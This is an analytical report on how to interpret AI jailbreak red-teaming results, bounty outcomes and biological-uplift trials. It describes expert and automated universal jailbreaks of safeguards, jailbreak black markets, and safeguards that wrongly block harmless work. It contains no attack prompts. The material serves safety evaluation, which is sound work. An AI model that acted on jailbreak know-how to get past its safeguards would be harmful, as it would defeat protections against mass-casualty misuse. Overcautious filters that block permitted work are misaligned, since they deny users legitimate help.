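In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that defences that had looked strong against fixed tests mostly failed against adaptive testers. Passing a fixed test is therefore weak evidence, and it is weaker still if developers adjusted the safeguard until it passed. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that avoids this tuning by never training safeguards on the red team's requests, except through routine repairs that would also happen in ordinary use.

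Expert campaigns are much more demanding, because the testers adapt. They also depend on the testers' motives, since an employee who owns shares in the company may not want to find a fault that delays a release. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues hires contractors with a record of beating safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and makes sure they hold no shares. It also drops contractors who do much worse than their peers.

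A public bounty attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire, and it usually pays only for successful attacks. Anthropic, for example, invited researchers to attack filters it had not yet released. This let the company fix faults before release, but the result applies to the released version only if Anthropic changed nothing important in between. A bounty hunter who finds a way through may also keep it secret or sell it instead of reporting it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer allows for this by watching black markets and buying any method whose price falls to what a novice could afford.

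Automated search can try far more variations than a person can. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds ways past even the best-defended systems. If only human testers have tried and failed to break a safeguard, their failure is now weaker evidence that it works, because a program may find what they missed. But a program that sends a huge number of requests might get its account banned in ordinary use, so its success may reveal a weak filter without showing that the whole screening regime would fail.

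The choice of attacks can matter as much as the method. AISI reported in November 2026 that this choice can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. Anyone judging a red-team result should ask who chose the attacks and whether they had a reason to prefer easy ones.

### From success rates to hours of effort

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give answers its developer forbids, and a universal one works across a range of harmful requests. If experts always succeed, another success proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but it can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. AISI therefore reports how long the experts took.

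AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later system's, a roughly 40-fold increase. The earlier system's weakness was already public, but the later system required a new attack. AISI gives the times for "an expert red-teamer" and doesn't state how many people tested each system.

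The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and no comparable figure shows whether the updates helped.

The effort needed to get past a safeguard varies widely by type of request. Xander Davies of AISI put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). A developer who quotes only the biological figure makes the product look far better defended against most other misuse than it is. Davies also found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones.

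A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work companies put into them.

The main argument for measuring effort is that it fits threat models, which already specify the adversary's time and money. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would not deter a criminal group, but one that takes 700 hours might deter someone working alone. Measuring effort also makes null results easier to interpret, because "nobody got through in 500 hours" is more precise than "nobody got through".

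But the time taken by a single attack is a very imprecise measure of how hard a system is to break. Suppose a different tester attacked each of AISI's two systems, and the chance of success was the same in every hour. If both systems were equally hard to break, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 40-fold in one direction or the other about one time in 20. AISI's account of how the two attacks differed makes luck a less likely explanation. With five testers per system, a gap that large between the averages would almost never arise by chance.

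The effort needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is attacking it. A team that has attacked ten similar systems will be faster on the eleventh, so a drop in the time needed may reflect better testers, and an increase may understate how much the safeguard has improved. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

A more serious problem is that only the first person has to find the jailbreak. If an expert takes 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak and it then appears on the internet, the next user may need only minutes to use it. Evaluators should therefore report how long a jailbreak takes to find, how long it takes to reuse, and how quickly the developer blocks it.

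AISI itself warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measurement doesn't cover whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Trials of what people can do with a model address that question.

### From effort to risk in an example safety case

A red-team result of seven hours or 700 hours is useful only if the reader knows how much effort would discourage an attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to find this out. Their threat model is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

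Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to carry out the threat would need to make. Red-team members try to get answers to these requests, in any order and wording they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. These grades produce a curve for each red-team member, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after each hour of work.

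Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long a ban would delay an attacker. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that this team can't use but a criminal could.

The next step is a model of how many people would spend that much time. The expected harm in a year is

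a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by the time people invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. An assistant without safeguards lets people reach the same chance of success sooner. Safeguards delay them by the time the red team measured. The added risk is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant at all.

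Suppose 20 people a year start an attempt, and half of those still trying give up every 250 hours. Anyone who finishes has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Finishing takes 2,000 hours without the assistant and 500 hours with it if it has no safeguards. The red team finds that getting the necessary answers past the safeguards takes another 500 hours, with 300 spent on the requests and 200 on replacing banned accounts.

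| | Hours needed | Share who persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2,000 | 0.4 percent | $8 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 500 | 25 percent | $500 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1,000 | 6.25 percent | $125 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds about $117 million a year. If the developer had set a threshold of $50 million before the test, it could not release the assistant until it raised the extra effort from 500 hours to about 780.

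Some of the assumptions matter much more than others. The next table shows the added harm when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, or harm from each success | $59 million | $234 million |
| Extra hours the safeguards impose | $242 million | $23 million |
| Hours before half the people give up | $8 million | $375 million |

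The estimate of added harm depends most on people's patience, meaning how long they persist. It rises almost 50-fold between the low and high values for patience, compared with about tenfold for the measured effort and fourfold for the number of attempts. No red team can measure patience, which Clymer and colleagues take from surveys of experts. In this example, a developer who already knows the effort to within 20 percent would learn little about the risk from more red-teaming, and more from better evidence about patience.

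The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, nobody needs the extra 500 hours any more, and the added harm rises to about $492 million a year. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore keeps testing after release, and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that risk will exceed the threshold.

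Whether a month is fast enough depends on how long the harmful project takes. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond. In the invented case, the project takes at least 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A newcomer couldn't finish within the month, but someone already close to finishing might. The plan fails against a harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues don't resolve such cases.

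They also concede that some of their assumptions are false. For example, they treat the number of attempts as fixed, although more people might try if a capable assistant were available, and they assume that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They call the model a "toy" with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose cautious values, but too much caution causes needless alarms and holds back products that are safe enough. The safety case is most useful for showing which assumptions a decision depends on, and a developer should publish a table like the one above along with the final figure.

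### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for approval to use Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A red-team result for Fable's filters therefore doesn't carry over to Mythos, where much of the protection comes from deciding who gets access. A red team would need to test that approval process.

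This arrangement makes it unusually easy to measure how much false alarms reduce performance, because the same model can do the same harmless tasks with and without the public safeguards. For version 5.1, paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Few companies publish such a direct measurement. This one covers only one kind of work, and the effect on a biologist's work could be quite different.

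Anthropic has also tried to reduce false alarms. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut by about 85 percent the number of times Fable 5 handed biology questions to its weaker fallback model. Since almost all such questions are harmless, most of the reduction was probably in false alarms. But loosening the threshold would also reduce false alarms, so readers need the miss rate before and after the change, measured with the same attacks.

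In the system card for its 5.1 models, a document released with the models that describes their safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin and that the safeguards still blocked some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious category, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected one.

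OpenAI makes mostly relative claims about its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the model's safeguards the company's "most robust yet". OpenAI then described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests, internal and external testing, and automated red-teaming. If both claims are true, the safeguards are improving, but readers still can't tell whether getting past them takes an hour or a month. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results for GPT-6 Astra don't automatically apply to it.

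OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is a stronger claim than one of a low miss rate alone, because a developer can't achieve both improvements just by moving a threshold. However, OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the safeguard has at least two settings, each with its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. If the testers' accounts were flagged, the testers faced a stricter model than a new adversary would.

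### A bounty with no universal jailbreak

The bounty result for Fable 5 is probably the most informative short disclosure of the year. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that, after extensive internal red-teaming, Anthropic ran an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The result is evidence of how hard it is to find such a jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a jailbreak would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. AISI's experts needed six or seven hours on other systems.

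The comparison depends on how skilled the testers were. Suppose Fable 5 were as weak as a system that AISI's experts break in seven hours. The chance that bounty hunters would fail to break it in 1,000 hours would be less than one in a million if they were ten times slower than the experts, and about one in four if they were 100 times slower. So the result is strong evidence if the participants were competent, and weak evidence if most were beginners who soon gave up. Anthropic could settle this by running the same bounty on an older system with a known weakness.

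Total hours also don't determine the number of independent trials. If 100 people each tried independently for ten hours and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate of a ten-hour campaign would be about 3 percent. Ten people who each tried for 100 hours and failed would add up to the same total, but the upper bound, now for a 100-hour campaign, would be about 26 percent.

The definition of failure is narrow because it excludes methods that aren't universal, and a method that worked on only one dangerous request might be all that a particular adversary needed. Within weeks of the bounty report, US export controls had taken Fable 5 off the market because of a reported jailbreak technique, and Anthropic added the new filter before the model returned in July. The null result may have been accurate and still have given no warning of an attack that the government considered serious.

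Success is just as hard to define when an outsider claims it. A researcher shared what appeared to be forbidden answers from Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources (SecurityWeek). Under the strictest rule, any forbidden answer is a failure of the safeguard, but Anthropic counts only answers that give real help. Anthropic's rule is closer to what the public cares about, but it needs an independent judge because the company has an interest in finding the answers harmless.

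According to the same June report, at least 95 percent of sessions ran without any fallback, so up to 5 percent triggered one. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the safeguards caught every one of those, then at a 5 percent fallback rate about one fallback in 500 would involve a malicious user. The 5 percent mostly measures inconvenience to honest customers, though the safeguards could still be worth it.

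The bounty is reasonable evidence that in June 2026 a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was hard for outsiders to find. It doesn't establish that the safeguards were good enough, since that would require a standard set in advance and evidence about narrower attacks. It is also out of date, because Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since.

Developers have understandable reasons for keeping such disclosures short: security, commercial secrecy, and the lack of an agreed industry scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Without a common scale, a count of successful jailbreaks could alarm readers over trivial ones or hide a serious one among them. Anthropic has proposed a scale so that companies and governments can discuss each case in consistent terms, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

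None of this justifies Anthropic leaving out how many people took part in the bounty, how they divided the hours, or which version they tested, since two sentences would cover all of it.

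## Judging claims that AI gives biological uplift

A model can give a forbidden answer without making anyone more dangerous. The answer may be wrong, the user may not understand it, or a search engine may lead to the same information. Uplift is how much the AI improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the best means they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the AI with similar people who have only ordinary tools.

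Suppose 30 of 100 people with an AI model complete a task. If 30 of 100 similar people complete it with a search engine, the model has added nothing. If only 10 do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Someone who watched only the people with the model would see 30 completions in both cases.

Researchers make the groups similar by assigning people to them at random. If people chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled might choose the AI group, and their better results would look like uplift.

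Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-teamers usually stop once a model produces harmful content, and rarely check what people could do with an ordinary web search. They also recommend testing the AI alone. If it scores as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its answers. They measure uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with the AI ÷ performance without it

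A ratio should come with the underlying rates. Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and from 10 to 50 percent both give a ratio of five, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds four successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has created a new ability. A small study can't establish that, because when 20 people without the AI all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

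A claim of uplift also needs to be more specific than "AI helps people make bioweapons." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that specifies the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison.

### Expert testers in 2023

The first public exercises had no comparison group. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited specialists in weapons of mass destruction to try to get dangerous help from the model. One of them, Lauren Kahn, found the procedural detail of the answers "a little bit novel" but was not alarmed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Nobody rigorously compared how fast people worked with and without GPT-4.

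The same year, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with both peaceful and harmful uses. The exercise had no control group either, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

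These exercises were good evidence that models would discuss dangerous subjects, and they gave developers a reason to build safeguards. But Kahn's calm and the classroom's alarming answers were both compatible with either large uplift or no uplift.

### Two studies of written plans

In January 2024 RAND researchers published a study with a comparison group. They had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, randomly assigning each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between the two groups, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time.

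With so few teams, the study could have reliably detected only a very large effect. If the teams were split about evenly, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly one and a half standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about 93 percent of the others. RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) objected that this may overstate the results, because the study measured only people's ability to produce a plan.

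OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

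With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. The model did not make people faster, and none of the differences in the main results was statistically significant. OpenAI warned that completeness scores might only be higher because AI-written answers are longer, since people don't always write down every detail they find.

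### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which Walsh thought might be an overstatement. Someone then wrote on a forum that an *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. That was wrong, because OpenAI had found an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. As a rough illustration, assume the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of two points. With 25 people in each half, the 95 percent interval for the gain of 0.88 points would run from about −0.3 to 2.0. The study could then rule out a gain of three points but not a gain of two.

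A footnote in the report seemed to contradict its headline. According to press coverage quoted in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, the footnote reported that GPT-4 gave all participants together a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy.

Both statements can be true. A combined test on 100 people can detect smaller effects than separate tests on 50. Researchers who run many tests also have to allow for chance results. OpenAI's study had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5 percent level would be 92 percent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so each of the 50 would need a p-value below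 0.1 percent.

Such a strict correction makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is the wrong tradeoff in safety research, where overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to report results with and without the correction, along with each effect's size and interval. That seems right, but it doesn't justify critics picking whichever result worries them most. The footnote is strong evidence if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data, and weaker if total accuracy was one of many measures.

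OpenAI's second threshold, for practical importance, treated a score of eight out of ten as a cause for concern. It counted how many people reached that score on each task. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Counting people above a threshold discards information about their exact scores, so it usually makes an effect harder to detect. For example, if two of 25 people reached the threshold without the model and six of 25 reached it with the model, the number would have tripled, but the difference would still not be statistically significant.

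The AI critic Gary Marcus saw "zero reason to get much comfort" from this analysis. He objected that participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas a real group could spend far longer, cooperate and learn by trial and error. He also pointed out that we could conclude nothing about GPT-5 from a reassuring result for GPT-4. Both are fair reasons to think the study inconclusive, but they are not evidence that GPT-4 was dangerous.

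### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither study tested whether anyone could do the physical work. Earlier hands-on studies, such as a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, were tiny. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

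The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

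Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. Together, the tasks served as proxies for skills needed to make a virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The team's preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The p-value was 0.759.

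The team changed its plan several times, including by relaxing some of the pass marks and switching to a statistical test better suited to small counts. It made these changes before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen them to favour either group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

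### What nine completions can exclude

The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, meaning slightly fewer completions with AI. To find its 95 percent interval, Hong and colleagues start with an interval for each group. The completion rate with AI (p₁) is 5.2 percent, with an interval from l₁ = 2.0 to u₁ = 12.6 percent. The rate without AI (p₂) is 6.6 percent, with an interval from l₂ = 2.8 to u₂ = 14.5 percent. The limits for the difference d are then

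lower limit = d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²] = −1.4 − 8.5 = −9.9 points

upper limit = d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²] = −1.4 + 8.3 = 6.9 points

The result is compatible with AI reducing completions a good deal, making no difference, or adding nearly seven percentage points. An increase of seven points on a base of 6.6 percent would more than double the number of people who finish. The interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.24 to 2.62, also includes a doubling.

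The interval is wide relative to the base because so few people finished. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to count as significant. The team had chosen the trial's size expecting about 19 percent to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completions from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A new trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

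Still, the trial excludes effects that many specialists expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for predictions before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it, a gain of 15 points, which is more than twice the upper limit of the interval.

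Someone who wants to show that uplift is small should use an equivalence test, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. In this test, researchers choose in advance the largest effect they could tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to find an increase, so they set no such limit. Their result would have passed with a limit of ten points and failed with a limit of five, and "no significant difference" would have described it accurately either way.

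### Signs of help along the way

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

These findings are suggestive but weaker than the p-value of 0.025 implies. The team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less similar.

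The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the steps are not independent trials. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step.

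Hong and colleagues combined this evidence in a statistical model that uses results on each task to inform estimates for the others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is a reason to run another trial but does not replace the main result.

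Participants in both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and people who used them more did not do significantly better. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

A senior author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), thinks the result shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists in their own specialities. The author adds that nobody knows yet whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

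Forecasters drew a similarly modest conclusion. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### Amazon's study of 527 people

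In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, published a much larger study of written plans, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 527 participants had at most some undergraduate training. Some planned with an unnamed model that had not yet been released, some used a search engine, and others planned with the search engine and then revised their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

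The researchers found no "material uplift" in biology, but their definition was demanding. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale, and both improvements had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons and requiring a second significant result reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. In the biology comparison for new plans, 49 people had the model and 90 did not. If the researchers made 30 comparisons, the correction raises the smallest difference they would usually detect from about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Requiring a second significant result makes a miss even more likely. Someone worried about a catastrophe would want the confidence interval for each difference as well as the verdict.

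The radiological results met the researchers' criteria, so the design could detect uplift in some circumstances. This makes the biology result more credible, but it is only a partial positive control because the effect in biology could be real but smaller.

Experts also rated 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans as equivalent to or better than expert instruction, above the study's 10 percent threshold for concern. The researchers applied this rating only to plans made with the model, so the figure doesn't measure uplift. If 19 percent of plans made with a search engine would have earned the same rating, the model added nothing on this measure.

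### From a study to a real attacker

Every study of uplift differs from a real attack in ways that can bias the result in either direction.

| Inference | Why a study may understate the AI's contribution | Why it may overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| From written plans to laboratory work | AI can also help people correct mistakes as they work | A good plan doesn't give anyone manual skill |
| From harmless tasks to dangerous ones | Small gains at each step multiply over a longer project | Real projects include obstacles that the study removed |
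| From novices to trained people | Trained people ask better questions and notice wrong answers | They need less help |
| From paid volunteers to motivated attackers | Attackers can take longer and learn to use the AI better | Attackers may be less able than the volunteers |
| From a model without safeguards to the product on sale | The product may have tools that the tested model lacked | Safeguards block some of the help |

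The gap between knowledge and practical skill seems to be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models clearly outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, and also outperformed experts. The laboratory trial found no comparable advantage in completing the core tasks. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written or computer-based test as proof of laboratory ability. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study, in which experts could only guess whether a plan would work.

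Researchers cannot ethically ask people to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test harmless tasks instead. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, including DNA from companies that may screen orders, and combine the steps unaided. The trial's completion rates for both groups therefore probably overstate how often real attackers would succeed.

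AI's measured benefit at a single step can be smaller or larger than its benefit over a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 80 to 85 percent. The chance of completing all ten then rises from about 11 to 20 percent, but a trial would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the five-point gain at a single step. If the project also has a step that only one person in 100 can do, with or without AI, the overall chance rises only from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

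Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating stand-in tasks by checking how well they predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest that a stand-in should explain at least 25 percent of the variation in that performance. That is a low threshold for a decision about mass harm, because it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task itself would remain untested.

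**Novices and trained people.** A common objection to the laboratory trial is that it tested the wrong people, because someone with training needs less help to become dangerous. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, which seems to support the objection, but only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The difference in models may therefore explain the gap as much as the difference in expertise.

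Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists in 2026. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Because the exercise was written, it can't establish how much trained people would gain in a laboratory. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. It wants researchers to start piloting these trials now.

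Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone for an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They had 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year on the project. More time would raise success rates both with and without AI. The gap between them could narrow if AI mainly saves time, because people without it may eventually catch up. It will grow if AI helps people past obstacles they could never overcome without it.

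The volunteers may also have been more able than most attackers. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test where the general population averages 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The laboratory trial removed the safety filters, so it measured how much the models could help someone who got past the safeguards. An ordinary customer would get less help from the same models. How much less depends on how hard the filters are to get past, which red-team exercises measure. Judging the risk requires both kinds of evidence, because the importance of a safeguard depends on how much uplift the model could give without it.

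OpenAI's study, by contrast, left out tools that customers could use. For security reasons, OpenAI switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis, which might have made the model more helpful.

### Results that age

RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4, and Hong and colleagues tested models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. The participants got GPT-5 only in the seventh of their eight weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. The upper limit of 6.9 points does not apply to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both available by November 2026, 15 months after the trial ended.

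Newer models are more capable, so the uplift is probably larger now, but nobody can calculate how much larger from the 2025 result. After seeing that result, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Their earlier predictions had been far too high, which may have made them too cautious this time. They raised their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent finished with AI and 5 percent without.

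Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be fast and cheap, but fitting the formula requires many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in their tasks, participants and outcomes. Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to uplift, since models with expert-level scores gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core tasks in the 2025 trial.

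METR's author proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside benchmark tests of each model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but much of that went into first-time setup. Adding another model to an existing trial is fairly simple.

Under this schedule, developers would release most models without trial results. METR's author thinks that may be tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds substantial uplift. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards after release, so it needs the evidence beforehand.
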